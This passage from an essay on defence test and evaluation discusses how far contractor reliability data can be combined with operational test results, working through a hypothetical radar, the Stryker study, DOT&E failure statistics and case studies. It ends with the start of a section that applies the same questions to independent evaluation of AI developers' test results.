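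Adding the two tests together gives eight failures in 1,200 hours, an average of 150 hours between failures, so the radar passes again. But the company's test supplied five-sixths of the hours, so the combined figure mostly reflects that test. The agency accepted those hours because the record was authentic, the radar was a production version and soldiers ran it. The radar could still fail at different rates in the two tests. In the operational test, crews may have towed it over rough tracks every night and let its filters clog during a simulated battle.

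The evaluator can keep the company's results separate from the operational results, pool them, give the company's test hours less weight, or estimate how much harder the operational test was and correct for it. Each method gives a different answer for this radar.

### What 200 hours can show

Evaluators have usually not combined data from different test phases. According to Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, DOT&E and many service test agencies used only operational data to assess operational reliability. Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman say in *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models* that nearly every published analysis of a major weapon's reliability uses only data from the last test phase, typically because that phase examined the most representative version of the system.

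This is a good reason, but it leaves very little data. Three failures in 200 hours give a 95 percent interval of about 28 to 323 hours for the true average time between failures, so the radar could be very unreliable or very reliable.

A short test also makes it hard to show with confidence that a radar is reliable enough. If the Army wants 80 percent confidence that the radar averages 120 hours between failures, the radar has to complete all 200 hours of the test without a failure. A radar with a true average of 200 hours, far better than required, has only a 37 percent chance of doing so.

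The Army faced this problem with the Stryker, a family of wheeled armored vehicles, and asked the National Research Council for help. In *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* (National Academies, 2004), the council's panel concluded that the planned operational test had too few trials to support the usual significance tests. It suspected the same of most of the largest weapons programs. The panel advised the Army's testers to seriously consider adding information from developmental tests, training and similar systems.

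### Pooling, and why a small test rarely rules it out

Pooling means treating the hours from both tests as one test, so the evaluator has to assume that a failure is equally likely in an hour of either. In its chapter on reliability, *Combining Information in Practice*, the National Academies panel accepts pooling when the failure rates are roughly the same, but considers it essential to calculate the separate rates as well.

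An evaluator might check the assumption with a significance test. If the radar's failure rate was the same in both tests, each of the eight failures had a one-in-six chance of occurring in the operational test, because that test had 200 of the 1,200 hours. The chance of three or more occurring there is about 13 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, the evaluator can't reject equal rates, even though the observed rate was three times as high in the operational test.

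This result mainly shows that the tests produced few failures, though a company could cite it as permission to pool the data. With eight failures in all, the evaluator could reject equal rates only if at least four came from the operational test. If the true rate there were three times as high, the check would miss the difference about 65 percent of the time. Doubling the operational test wouldn't settle the matter either, because six failures in 400 hours, against the company's five in 1,000, would still give a probability of about 6 percent.

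In another National Academies chapter, *Examples of Combining Information*, the panel calls such checks on small samples "somewhat forgiving" and adds that moderate differences often don't matter in practice. That may be true of a radar that passes easily in both tests, but here the verdict depends on whether the data are pooled.

Pooling also works better for some measures than for others. The panel notes that every time a crew loads a Stryker onto a C-130 transport aircraft, in training or in a test, the Army gets valid evidence that the vehicle fits. Results from raids are harder to combine, because training raids differ from test raids in many ways.

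Even for reliability, adding up hours makes sense only if the failure rate stays constant as the equipment ages. Suppose the company ran one radar for 1,000 hours and the agency ran four for 50 hours each. If a bearing wears out after 600 hours, the agency's tests won't show it. If a badly soldered joint usually fails in the first 20 hours, the agency's four radars are more likely to reveal the defect than the company's one. The evaluator should look at which parts failed, and when, before adding the totals.

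### Count the contractor's hours at a discount

An evaluator who thinks the company's test is informative but easier than the operational test can count each hour of the company's test as a fraction of an hour. That fraction is the discount weight, *a*. A weight of 0 excludes the company's data, and a weight of 1 counts them in full, which is the same as pooling.

If the radar fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of a given record of *r* failures in *T* hours is proportional to λ^r × e^(−λT). To discount the company's test, the evaluator raises its term to the power *a*, a method statisticians call a power prior. This gives λ^(5a) × e^(−1000aλ), the same term as if the company had seen 5*a* failures in 1,000*a* hours.

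The evaluator multiplies this by the term for the operational test, λ³ × e^(−200λ). In Bayesian statistics, the calculation also needs a prior, a description of what the evaluator believed about the rate before seeing any data. A prior proportional to 1/λ is a common choice for someone who wants to assume very little. The product is the posterior, an updated description of the rate, and here it is a gamma distribution:

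λ ~ Gamma(5a + 3, 1000a + 200)

The mean of this distribution is the first number divided by the second. The reciprocal of the mean, (1000a + 200) / (5a + 3), is the estimated number of hours between failures.

| Weight | The company's test counts as | Estimated hours between failures | Probability that the radar averages at least 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 67 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 1 failure in 200 hours | 100 | 43% |
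| 0.4 | 2 failures in 400 hours | 120 | 56% |
| 1 | 5 failures in 1,000 hours | 150 | 78% |

At a weight of 0.2, the company's test counts for as many hours as the operational test, and the radar still fails. It passes only if the weight is at least 0.4. The evaluator therefore only has to decide whether an hour of the company's test should count for at least two-fifths of an hour of the operational test, and can reach a verdict without knowing the exact weight.

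Passing this way would still be weak evidence that the radar meets the requirement. At a weight of 0.4, the estimate just meets it, but the probability that the radar does is only 56 percent. Even with full pooling, that probability is 78 percent, so if the Army wanted to be 80 percent sure, it would have to reject the radar at every weight.

The result also depends on how the analyst summarizes the posterior. At a weight of 0.2, the inverse of the average failure rate is 100 hours. Averaging the hours between failures over the same posterior gives 133 hours, because a small chance that the radar is very reliable pulls that average up. Both calculations are correct, but they lead to opposite verdicts, so the evaluator should choose both the summary and the weight before the test.

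### Estimate how much harder the field is

A discount weight reduces how much the company's data count but doesn't correct them. At any weight above zero, the company's test still counts as evidence of 200 hours between failures. If the evaluator believes that field conditions double the failure rate, adjusting the figure directly makes more sense.

The National Research Council's panel describes such an adjustment. Rough ground and unskilled driving might overload a vehicle's parts twice as often in an operational test as in a developmental one, which would about double the failure rate. If evaluators had seen roughly the same ratio for the same kind of part on several earlier systems, they could apply it to a new system.

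For the radar, a ratio of two means that 1,000 of the company's hours are as demanding as 500 hours in the field, so the five failures count against 500 hours. Adding the operational test gives eight failures in 700 hours, or 88 hours between failures, so the radar fails.

Dickinson and colleagues report that reliability in a typical vehicle program drops by 20 to 50 percent in operational testing. If the radar's reliability dropped as a vehicle's does, its combined average would be 125 hours with a 20 percent drop and 88 hours with a 50 percent drop. The radar passes only if the drop is less than about 24 percent, so it would fail over most of that range.

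The evaluator rarely knows the ratio of the field failure rate to the rate in the company's test, but can use the data to estimate it. Suppose that, before the operational test, the evaluator considers three possibilities equally likely: the field rate is the same as in the company's test, twice as high or three times as high. If the company's test had five failures in 1,000 hours and the operational test has three in 200, the probability that the rates are the same falls from 33 percent to 17 percent. The probability of a doubled rate rises to 39 percent, and that of a tripled rate to 45 percent. Averaging the field failure rate over the three possibilities, weighted by these probabilities, gives an estimated mean time between failures of about 82 hours.

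The significance test couldn't reject equal rates, yet the same data make equal rates the least likely of the three possibilities. Both results can hold because the first method tests only whether the data rule out equal rates, while the Bayesian calculation compares equal rates with the alternatives.

But data from one radar provide little information about the ratio. If the evaluator starts with no idea how large the ratio might be, the company's test adds nothing to the field estimate, which returns to 67 hours. The evaluator has to learn the ratio from other data, such as earlier programs or several versions of the same system.

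A hierarchical model does this formally. Its lower level gives each version of a system its own failure rate. Its upper level describes what the versions have in common, such as how their rates are spread and how much worse they all do in the field. The estimate for a version with plenty of data depends mostly on that data, while the estimate for a version with few failures depends more on data from the other versions. *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, a 2023 guide, similarly lists developmental results as a source for a prior, but as data from a related, different distribution.

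### The Stryker study

Dickinson and colleagues tried this on 2003 tests of the Army's Stryker vehicle. They studied eight versions, including the basic infantry carrier, that share a chassis but carry different equipment. They left out the nuclear, biological and chemical reconnaissance version because it was on a different schedule. The Army required an average of 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that keep a vehicle from entering service or force the crew to remove it from service immediately.

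In developmental tests, the vehicles drove 192,793 miles and had 131 aborts, or one every 1,472 miles. In the two-week operational test, they drove 66,749 miles and had 68 aborts, or one every 982 miles. The roads, drivers and mission lengths differed between the developmental and operational tests.

Before fitting a model, the researchers had to correct the data. Nine aborts had a recorded distance of zero because mechanics had found a second failure while repairing the first. The second failure must have developed while the vehicle was being driven, so the researchers filled in plausible distances. The results hardly depended on which distances they chose.

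They then gave each version its own reliability and assumed that moving to the operational test multiplied every version's reliability by the same factor. They estimated this factor at 0.83, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 1.26, and put the probability that reliability was lower in the operational test at 83 percent. Even with 199 aborts, they couldn't rule out that the vehicles were more reliable in that test.

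The table compares estimates from each test alone with the combined estimate for operational conditions, all in miles between aborts. Each single-test estimate is miles divided by aborts.

| Version | Aborts in operational test | Developmental test alone | Operational test alone | Combined estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 35 | 1,580 | 857 | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Engineer | 13 | 717 | 290 | 608 (344–1,043) |
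| Antitank missile | 12 | 1,770 | 861 | 1,541 (870–2,649) |
| Mortar carrier | 4 | 529 | 1,130 | 1,175 (504–2,412) |
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2,158 | 2,687 | 2,130 (1,038–4,185) |
| Commander's | 1 | 2,196 | 8,494 | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Fire support | 1 | 2,217 | 2,306 | 2,114 (993–4,247) |
| Medical evacuation | 0 | No data | No estimate | 2,529 (751–7,245) |

The commander's vehicle is the best example of why to combine data. In the operational test, six of these vehicles drove a total of 8,494 miles with one abort, so the usual method gives an average of 8,494 miles between aborts, even though no vehicle drove more than about 2,000. That would be a fourfold improvement since the developmental tests, and the Army had made no major design changes that could explain it. The combined estimate of 2,664 miles is much more believable. The researchers could also estimate the medical vehicle's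 reliability, although it had no aborts, by using data from the other seven vehicle types. The interval for that estimate is wide because they knew little about the vehicle.

The results for the infantry carrier and the antitank vehicle are more worrying, because both vehicles miss the 1,000-mile requirement on operational data alone but exceed it in the combined estimate. Part of this change comes from the earlier miles, which were easier, and part may come from using a different method. The usual calculation assumes a constant failure rate, while the combined estimates use a Weibull distribution, which lets the rate rise or fall with distance. The researchers found that the rate fell, meaning that vehicles were more likely to fail soon after a repair than many miles later.

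That could explain why the model estimates a fall of 17 percent when the raw totals suggest a third. The operational test had many vehicles driving short distances, so more of its miles fell in the stretch where failures were likely, and the model would attribute some of the extra aborts to short runs instead of hard conditions. But the National Research Council's panel warned that if evaluators mix groups with different constant failure rates, the combined rate appears to fall even though no group's rate does.

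The assumption of one shared factor should also be checked. Only three versions had more than four aborts in the operational test, and on simple averages all three did much worse than before, by 46 percent for the infantry carrier, 51 percent for the antitank vehicle and 60 percent for the engineer vehicle. The versions that seemed to hold steady or improve had between one and four aborts each. A common factor of 0.83 may therefore understate the decline in the vehicles for which the operational test provided the most evidence.

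Dickinson and colleagues call the combined estimates more accurate and more precise. The study supports greater precision for versions with few failures, and the case of the commander's vehicle makes it plausible that the estimates for those versions are also more accurate. But the researchers didn't compare their estimates with how reliable the vehicles later proved in service, so they haven't shown that accuracy improved. They present the work as a proof of concept and say that each new combination needs a model that fits the data and the physical causes of failure.

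### How assumptions become results

Fronczyk and colleagues later described a simpler version of the Stryker model. They restricted the shared factor to values between 0 and 1, so the model could show the vehicles doing worse in the operational test but never better. This restriction is prudent for contractor data, but it also means that the modeler has settled part of the answer in advance.

In a second example, Fronczyk and colleagues made the opposite kind of assumption, that repairs could only reduce failures. The example is an invented family of four vehicles that goes through three rounds of testing with repairs in between. Their model showed all four vehicles improving, from about 50 miles between failures to 60 and then to about 90. A conventional analysis of the same data showed improvement in only two. They acknowledge that their model makes improvement certain, and recommend testing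 how much the results depend on such assumptions.

A model like this would be a poor way to decide whether a company's repairs worked. For the radar, it would assume that the new cooling fan was at least as good as the old one, which the company has yet to show.

*Bayesian modeling and test planning for multiphase reliability assessment* (Gilman, Fronczyk and Wilson, 2019) proposes a related model based on the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armored truck. The model combines data from three phases of testing and shares information between vehicles through the components they have in common. Sharing by component makes sense because two vehicles with the same brakes may differ in everything else.

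The National Research Council's panel also wanted evaluators to separate failures by cause. Mechanics who examine a broken bearing may be able to tell whether a sudden shock or ordinary wear destroyed it. Rough driving in an operational test would produce more shocks but might make little difference to an electronic part, and a single ratio for the whole vehicle hides these differences.

Combining data in this way depends on old records. The panel recommended that the Defense Department pay for an archive of test data and that the Army's testers strengthen their statistical skills. It noted that neither industry nor the department usually keeps such data in a usable form, because the benefit goes to a later program. Eight years later, the National Academies reported a lack of progress in getting contractors to share their data with government testers.

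### When good early data hide a bad result

Critics of combining data can point out that the weight is a judgment. No one can tell from the radar's test record whether a company hour is worth 0.2 or 0.4 of a field hour, and the verdict depends on which value is used. An evaluator under pressure to keep a program on schedule could choose 0.4 and defend it.

Good early results can also hide a failure even when everyone is honest. The National Research Council's panel works through a case in which experts expect a system to fail in about 5 percent of trials and are nearly certain that the true rate is below 25 percent. The system then fails in 10 of 20 trials, but combining the experts' prior estimate with the test results gives a failure rate of only about 20 percent. The panel concludes that the prior was probably inappropriate and that someone should examine how the experts arrived at it.

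The same thing can happen to the radar. The next table shows how often two different radars would pass a 200-hour operational test, given the company's five failures in 1,000 hours. One radar averages 60 hours between failures in the field, which is half the requirement, and the other averages 200.

| Weight on the company's data | Failures allowed in the operational test | Chance that the 60-hour radar passes | Chance that the 200-hour radar passes |
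|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 35% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 57% | 98% |
| 1 | 5 | 88% | Over 99% |

With full pooling, the Army would accept a radar with half the required reliability seven times out of eight, because the company's data would almost decide the outcome before the operational test. With no company data, the Army would reject a good radar about once in four tests. Giving the company's data a weight of 0.2 protects the good radar fairly well, but more than doubles the bad one's chance of passing compared with using no company data.

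These figures give evaluators a better way to choose the weight than arguing about how similar the tests feel. Evaluators can work out the table before the operational test and ask which mistake would do the Army less harm. For an air-defense radar, a low weight seems right, since crews may die if a bad radar passes and then fails during a raid, while a good radar that narrowly fails the test can be tested further. Evaluators also have little reason to start out optimistic. In 2015, the Institute for Defense Analyses found that only about half of the systems under Defense Department oversight met their reliability requirements.

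### Fix the weight first, then report both figures

Evaluators can answer much of the criticism by fixing the weight before they see the operational results. The service test agency could put the weight, the model and the choice of summary in its test concept, alongside the scoring criteria. If the agency later finds that the company's test differed from the plan, it can lower the weight but should record why.

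The National Research Council's panel suggested something similar. It advised the Army's testers to write a mock evaluation report well before the operational test, using made-up data, and to include the models and calculations they intended to use. For the radar, the agency could invent results with zero, three and six failures and calculate the verdict for each. If the radar would pass with three failures in 200 hours and everyone is uncomfortable with that, they can lower the weight while no company's product is at stake.

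Fixing the weight early keeps an analyst from choosing it to get a particular answer, but it doesn't prevent the weight from being too generous. The agency should therefore also report the result without the company's data. For the radar, it might write that the operational test alone gives 67 hours, that the agreed weight of 0.2 gives 100, and that the radar would pass only at a weight of 0.4 or above. A reader who trusts the company's test more than the agency does can then see how much more weight it would need to change the verdict.

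If the combined and separate results agree, the choice of weight hardly matters. If they disagree, more testing may be the most useful response. Suppose the agency runs the radar for another 400 hours and it keeps failing once every 67 hours. The agency will then have recorded nine failures in 600 hours. Even fully pooling those results with the company's 1,000 hours gives only 114 hours between failures, which is no longer enough for the radar to pass.

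Complexity is another drawback. Dickinson and colleagues warn that their method demands much more statistical knowledge than dividing miles by failures. An official who can't follow the model has to trust the person who built it, and a program office could exploit that. Where a single weight is good enough, it is easier to check, because anyone can redo the calculation on one line.

### Why two offices analyze the same data

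The Department of Defense favors these methods. DoDI 5000.98 calls for "Bayesian or similar inference methods" to make efficient use of contractor, developmental, operational and live fire data, and to update test plans as results arrive. It doesn't specify a discount weight or a model, so evaluators can follow it and still disagree about the radar.

The service test agency and DOT&E's staff, who analyze the data separately under paragraph 4.4.b, can therefore reach different verdicts. The agency might give the company's data a weight of 0.4 and find that the radar just meets its requirement. DOT&E might leave those data out and report 67 hours. Since both offices had the same eight failures, officials would know that the dispute was about how closely the company's test resembled the field.

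A second analysis offers little protection against an optimistic weight if both offices adopt it, just as it offers little protection against a flaw in a shared test plan. DOT&E's staff could avoid this by recording their own weight when they decide whether to concur with the test concept, before either office has seen the operational results. Their weight can differ from the agency's, and a disagreement recorded then is more credible than one that appears after the radar has failed.

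If the agency's report gives generous weight to the contractor's data, DOT&E can challenge that in its own report, but only for programs on the oversight list. If the radar isn't on the list, the agency's report may be the only place to learn that it failed once every 67 hours when soldiers operated it.

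## Check the method against what happened in real programs

The radar is hypothetical, so its company's flattering results are not evidence about real weapons. The department's records show that many systems fall short in operational tests. The records are less clear on whether earlier data misled anyone, because most published counts cover every system that reached an operational test, including those that had already done badly in development.

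### How often systems fall short

Concern about failed operational tests led the department to commission the Defense Science Board's *Developmental Test & Evaluation* (2008). The board's task force reported that about half the programs completing an initial operational test since 2000 were "not operationally effective and/or suitable." One passage of its summary says they failed on both counts, which would be much worse. But DiPetto, a deputy director in the department's developmental test office, wrote in *Implementing the 2007 Developmental Test & Evaluation Defense Science Board Results* (2008) that about half the programs had not earned both ratings, so the figure includes programs that failed on only one.

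The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) gathers several longer counts, most of which cover only reliability. The newest figures are in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which compares the year ending in September 2025 with the previous nine.

| Source | Systems and years | What counts as falling short | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | Programs completing an initial operational test from 2000 until the 2008 report | Not effective, not suitable, or both | About 50% |
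| National Research Council | 170 systems under DOT&E since 1985 | Reliability requirement not demonstrated | 30% |
| National Research Council | Operational tests of major systems, 1985–1990 | Reliability requirement missed | 59% |
| National Research Council | Operational tests of major systems, 1996–2000 | Reliability requirement missed | 80% |
| National Research Council | 52 evaluations sent to Congress, 2006–2011 | Reliability threshold missed | 50% |
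| DOT&E | 167 systems, fiscal 2016–2024 | Not rated effective | 47% |
| DOT&E | 159 systems, fiscal 2016–2024 | Not rated suitable | 52% |
| DOT&E | 11 systems, fiscal 2025 | Not rated effective | 64% |
| DOT&E | 13 systems, fiscal 2025 | Not rated suitable | 77% |

The 30 percent figure for all systems since 1985 looks too low if 59 to 80 percent of major tests missed their reliability requirements in two periods. The figures may differ partly because the higher ones count tests of the most expensive systems, while the 30 percent counts systems of every size. A system can also fail one test and meet its requirement in a later one.

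Ratings of so few systems vary widely from year to year, so the poor 2025 results may partly reflect chance. If rates had stayed the same as in the previous nine years, four or fewer of 11 systems would still earn an effective rating about 20 percent of the time, and three or fewer of 13 would earn a suitable rating about 6 percent of the time. DOT&E also rated four of the seven systems that fell short on effectiveness as partially effective.

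Failing an operational test didn't always hurt a program. The department cancelled none of the 52 systems in the 2006–2011 evaluations, according to the National Research Council.

A high failure rate also does not prove that the early data were wrong. The Defense Science Board found that when a system had major shortcomings, the officials who certified it as ready for operational testing usually knew the risk. Major suitability problems still rarely delayed the test, because money was short, long-term upkeep had a low priority and troops needed equipment quickly. Anyone who accepted the early data on such a system would have expected it to fail.

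### How often the failure came as a surprise

Congress complained in 2010 that operational testers were finding faults that developmental testers should have caught. DOT&E responded with a yearly survey, which it describes in *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*. In the fiscal 2013 edition, Gilmore, then its director, listed 44 programs with significant problems.

Press accounts differ on what the 44 programs have in common. According to *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014), operational testers discovered problems in all of them, and in a dozen the problems were new. AINonline's *Global Hawk Block 40 Among Programs with Testing Issues* (2014) describes four categories, and only the worst covers problems discovered during operational testing. Another category covers programs, such as one version of the Global Hawk drone, that still had to correct known faults. The second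 account fits DOT&E's stated purpose better, because the survey was also meant to flag known problems before upcoming tests.

If so, about a quarter of the listed programs surprised their operational testers. These programs included the Army's battlefield communications network, an air-to-air missile and a lightweight torpedo. The survey lists only programs with problems, so it can't show how often surprises occur among all programs.

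Testers found many cybersecurity faults late that could have been found earlier. According to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, the 2013 report covered 33 systems, and developmental testers could have discovered about 90 percent of the vulnerabilities. The contractors' data on these systems may have been accurate, but if nobody had tried to break in, the data couldn't show whether an attacker would succeed.

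The closest thing to a direct comparison of developmental and operational test results is a chart in the National Research Council's chapter on operational testing. It covers 44 major Army systems tested between 1995 and 2004, unrelated to Gilmore's 44 programs. Each system had results from both kinds of test, taken close together in time and based on the same kind of reliability measure. The chart shows which systems met their requirement in both tests, in only one, or in neither. The panel gives no totals for these groups, but it concludes that reliability estimates from operational tests tend to be considerably lower than those from late developmental tests.

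### Why early results look better

The National Research Council's panel gives four likely reasons. Developmental testers use highly trained operators, leave out enemy forces and countermeasures, often let operators know what will happen next, and only simulate some functions.

Paul Ellner, an Army reliability analyst who spoke at the panel's workshop, gave an example of how large the effect can be. In a developmental test, the contractor's technicians operated a turreted vehicle while it stood still and drew electricity from the base. The turret accounted for 8 percent of the failure rate. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret accounted for 60.4 percent.

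Analysts could adjust the early figure to reflect the vehicle's planned use. If a vehicle spends 10 percent of a test on rough ground but will spend 80 percent of its missions there, they can give the failures on rough ground more weight. When they reweighted the turret vehicle's developmental results this way, the turret's share of failures rose to 23.9 percent, which was closer but still far too low. For every 100 failures elsewhere in the vehicle, there were about 9 turret failures in the raw developmental data, 31 after reweighting, and 153 in the operational test.

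Reweighting can only give more weight to failures that occurred in the test. The developmental testers had never driven the vehicle, so they had no data on how driving affected the turret.

The Army had also lost many of the people who could have made early tests more realistic. Its developmental test command once had soldiers with recent field experience who were trained as testers. By 2000 the command had cut its military staff by 97 percent, according to the Defense Science Board.

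But better testing doesn't fix a weak design. The first example in *State of Reliability* (2010), a DOT&E memo on programs with reliability problems, is a set of new systems for Army infantry brigades. DOT&E chose it because the Army paid more attention to reliability than the other services did. In tests in 2009 and 2010, all the systems still fell significantly below their reliability requirements, and DOT&E thought they couldn't meet them without an extensive effort to design for reliability.

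### A GPS receiver accepted for one aircraft

In September 2025, the Army's special operations command ran a combined developmental and operational test of a new military GPS receiver. The receiver picks up a more secure signal than older models, and the department wants to install it in several kinds of aircraft and ships. For this test, the Army fitted it to the MQ-1C Gray Eagle drone.

DOT&E's *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise* reports that DOT&E had approved the test plan and that its staff observed the test to judge the receiver's effectiveness and suitability. These are two of the conditions that matter most for later use, and meeting them meant that one test could serve both the developers and the independent evaluators.

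DOT&E limited the conclusions the data could support. The Gray Eagle doesn't pass data to GPS-guided weapons, so the test couldn't show whether the receiver would give a bomb the right coordinates before release. DOT&E still requires a test on a weapons platform such as the B-2 bomber, and another on a ship. More Gray Eagle flights wouldn't remove the need for these tests, because the drone would never send coordinates to a weapon.

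The B-2 was supposed to go first. Defense Daily's *Gray Eagle Became MGUE Aviation Lead Platform Due to Development Challenges* reports that problems with the bomber led the department to make the drone the lead aircraft. The switch was a reasonable way to get some evidence sooner, but it postponed the harder question. A program office could easily mislead people by announcing only that the receiver had "completed operational testing on an aircraft".

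DOT&E had not reached a conclusion when it issued its annual report. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finalizing Report On Gray Eagle As Lead Aviation Platform For MGUE* later reported that the office was completing its evaluation, which would be classified. The case shows how an evaluator can accept a shared test within limits, but it doesn't yet show that the accepted data were right.

DOT&E plans to use old data differently for the new ground system that will control the GPS satellites. In March 2025, it paid for a cyber assessment of the current control system. It will include those results in its report on the replacement, but only for comparison.

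### A test plan refused, then partly reused

The Navy meant to begin the initial operational test of the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, in January 2023. DOT&E refused to approve the plan because faults in the equipment for intercepting signals prevented realistic testing. By the fiscal 2025 report, the Navy still hadn't started the test.

Despite the refusal, DOT&E let the Navy run the parts of the plan on imagery and resistance to cyberattack as integrated tests. It later did the same for the parts on intercepting radar signals and communications. The Navy could therefore collect data under conditions DOT&E had already reviewed while continuing to repair the drone.

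This seems a better arrangement than either approving the whole plan or making every tester wait. If the imagery equipment doesn't change, the Navy may not need to repeat that work. But the imagery results may be years old when the operational test begins, so the testers will have to check whether later changes affected the results.

DOT&E rarely refuses a plan outright. In fiscal 2025, according to its annual report, it approved 87 individual test plans and refused one. It also refused one test master plan. In both cases, the program lacked the resources to validate simulations that the evaluation needed. Testers of the F-35 fighter, for example, couldn't create dense enemy defenses in open air, so they used a simulator called the Joint Simulation Environment, which DOT&E considered critical to an adequate operational test.

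An approved plan doesn't guarantee a good test, either. In the same year, DOT&E rated the testing behind 26 system evaluations and found it adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Its reasons for the lower ratings included test articles that didn't represent the fielded system, and too little data. Many of these tests presumably followed plans from earlier years, so the figures don't measure how the 87 newly approved plans will turn out. But they suggest that an evaluator should also check, after the test, whether it met the plan's conditions.

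### When early tests settled too little

The Navy's Next Generation Jammer is a pod that EA-18G aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radar. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E had results from integrated tests, and the first unit to deploy with the pod was pleased with it. DOT&E still wrote that it could "not draw definitive conclusions" about effectiveness or suitability, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related*. The jammer still had reliability problems, by then mostly in its software.

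According to FlightGlobal, DOT&E found a year later that the new pod performed as well as the old one, and sometimes better, against the threats tested on open-air ranges. But DOT&E rated it "currently not suitable" for operational missions, mainly because it was still unreliable.

DOT&E was right to wait, but the integrated data weren't misleading. They had already shown the weakness that kept the jammer from passing a year later. This fits the earlier point that a bad result from an early test is stronger evidence than a good one. If DOT&E had accepted the data only as evidence about reliability, it would have reached much the same answer sooner.

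The same FlightGlobal article reports that the F/A-18's new infrared sensor detected realistic targets at useful ranges, but in the initial operational test it showed problems that limited its use in air combat. The sensor might have looked better on early measurements alone, because a contractor test could have measured its detection range accurately without showing much about whether a pilot could fight with it.

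In fiscal 2008, the B-2 bomber's new radar performed marginally in development, and the Air Force changed its configuration many times. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, DOT&E expected this history and the small number of flight hours set aside for the dedicated test to make the radar hard to vet fully. Accepting the earlier data would have been especially useful with so few hours, but the changes made those data harder to accept. A program that wants a short operational test therefore has a strong reason to settle the design first.

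The question of whether to accept the contractor's data hardly arose for the MQ-25, a drone that will operate from aircraft carriers. DOT&E reports that it didn't observe the prototype's tests and that the Navy didn't intend them to inform an early operational assessment. The Navy received the first development aircraft for flight testing only in May 2025. Observers at the prototype's tests might have learned something useful years earlier, but they might also have learned little that applied to the final aircraft, which was DOT&E's view of the T-7A prototypes.

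### What reuse has saved

The clearest published saving is the $240 million that the Navy expected from coordinating its ship-defense tests, about 22 percent of what separate tests would have cost. The estimate covered the period to 2015, but Gilmore presented it in 2011, so part of it was a forecast. It also depends on the cost of separate tests that the Navy never ran.

The unnamed program that counted its developmental firings toward the operational sample also saved test assets and range time. Wilson and colleagues, who described the program, didn't report how much money this saved, and outsiders can't easily check the saving without knowing which program it was.

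In both cases, the testers saved resources by changing the tests before running them. Neither case shows how much an evaluator can save by accepting a contractor's finished results, which is usually what people mean when they complain about duplicate testing. Even if reusing a finished test may be free, the evaluator has to spend resources checking it and may still reject it.

Supporters of integrated testing often describe savings they expect. The Defense Science Board predicted lower costs in its summary but gave no amount. In the abstract *Integrated Testing Efficiencies*, Pierson and McFarland, two Navy officers who led F/A-18 testing, promised to estimate the cost and schedule savings from using the method more efficiently. They also warned that the method may take substantial effort at first, because testers have to examine how they have always collected data and overcome institutional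 resistance.

In a DOT&E study of 115 delayed programs, problems in conducting tests contributed to the delay in 26 programs, or 23 percent, and were never the only cause. The most common cause was a performance problem that testers had discovered. So removing duplicate tests alone probably wouldn't shorten most of these delays by much. Integrated testing could help more by revealing performance problems while they are still cheap to fix. DOT&E has an interest in showing that testing doesn't cause delays, but the result is consistent with GAO's view that the trouble often starts before testing.

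### Why these cases can't settle the matter

Nobody assigns programs to integrated testing at random. A program with a sound design and a cooperative contractor can share data easily, and would probably have done well with separate tests too. Another program may combine its tests because it is already late, which will make the method look worse than it is. Any difference in their results would therefore depend more on the programs than on the method.

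The cases also come from programs that DOT&E chose to oversee, which tend to be expensive or important. Some of the best evidence is classified. For example, the public can read that a new missile defense system for Guam showed an initial ability to intercept a medium-range ballistic missile. DOT&E puts further information in a classified report, so outsiders have little way to judge how much DOT&E relied on earlier tests.

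Errors in accepted data are even harder to count, because an evaluator who accepts a measurement often cancels the test that would have checked it. Suppose evaluators accept 100 contractor measurements, 10 of them badly wrong, and later testers happen to repeat 20 of the 100. The testers will find about two of the errors. Counting only known errors would then suggest an error rate of about 2 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

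Testers could correct for this by choosing the 20 measurements at random and reporting the error rate among them. They would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors, and their estimate wouldn't depend on which faults happened to cause trouble. This would reduce the savings somewhat, but it would show whether the evaluators' judgment was any good.

The National Research Council's panel recommended more broadly that there be a database for comparing developmental and operational reliability estimates, and that the department track how systems perform in the field after their operational tests. The panel thought that comparing estimates with field performance was the only way to know whether methods for combining data work when designs keep changing. The Stryker researchers had no such comparison for their combined estimates.

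### DOT&E's reports leave public view

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Defense Department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture," according to POGO. Military Times reports that an official gave a more specific reason, saying that foreign adversaries could use artificial intelligence tools to build detailed profiles of US military weaknesses from the reports.

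That concern has some merit, because decades of reports on hundreds of systems could reveal which weaknesses persist, even if a single report about a jammer's software may tell an adversary little. But the old reports had been public for years, so any government that wanted them probably has copies. Withholding new reports would protect more, but it would also hide current problems from the public that pays for the weapons.

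Critics also argue that the removal is illegal. In their letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross point out that all the reports were unclassified. The law requires a version for Congress that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls." They asked the department to restore the reports immediately and to answer their questions by 26 August. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate a separate federal law, which requires the Pentagon to publish the reports it must send to Congress.

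Accounts differ on how completely the reports disappeared. Military Times reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the collection. POGO found that the files were still on the department's website on 17 August, although the links were gone. Both could be true if the page listing the reports required a card but the files did not.

POGO has put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists on its own website. When it announced the archive on 31 August, it said the originals were still far less accessible than before. The archive preserves what DOT&E has already published, but readers need a new report every year to follow a program like the jammer.

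## Turn the conditions into requirements for AI developers' results

The developer of a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, can test how well the model writes code, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or whether it could help someone make a weapon. An outside evaluator who reads the results is in much the same position as the Army with the radar company's data.

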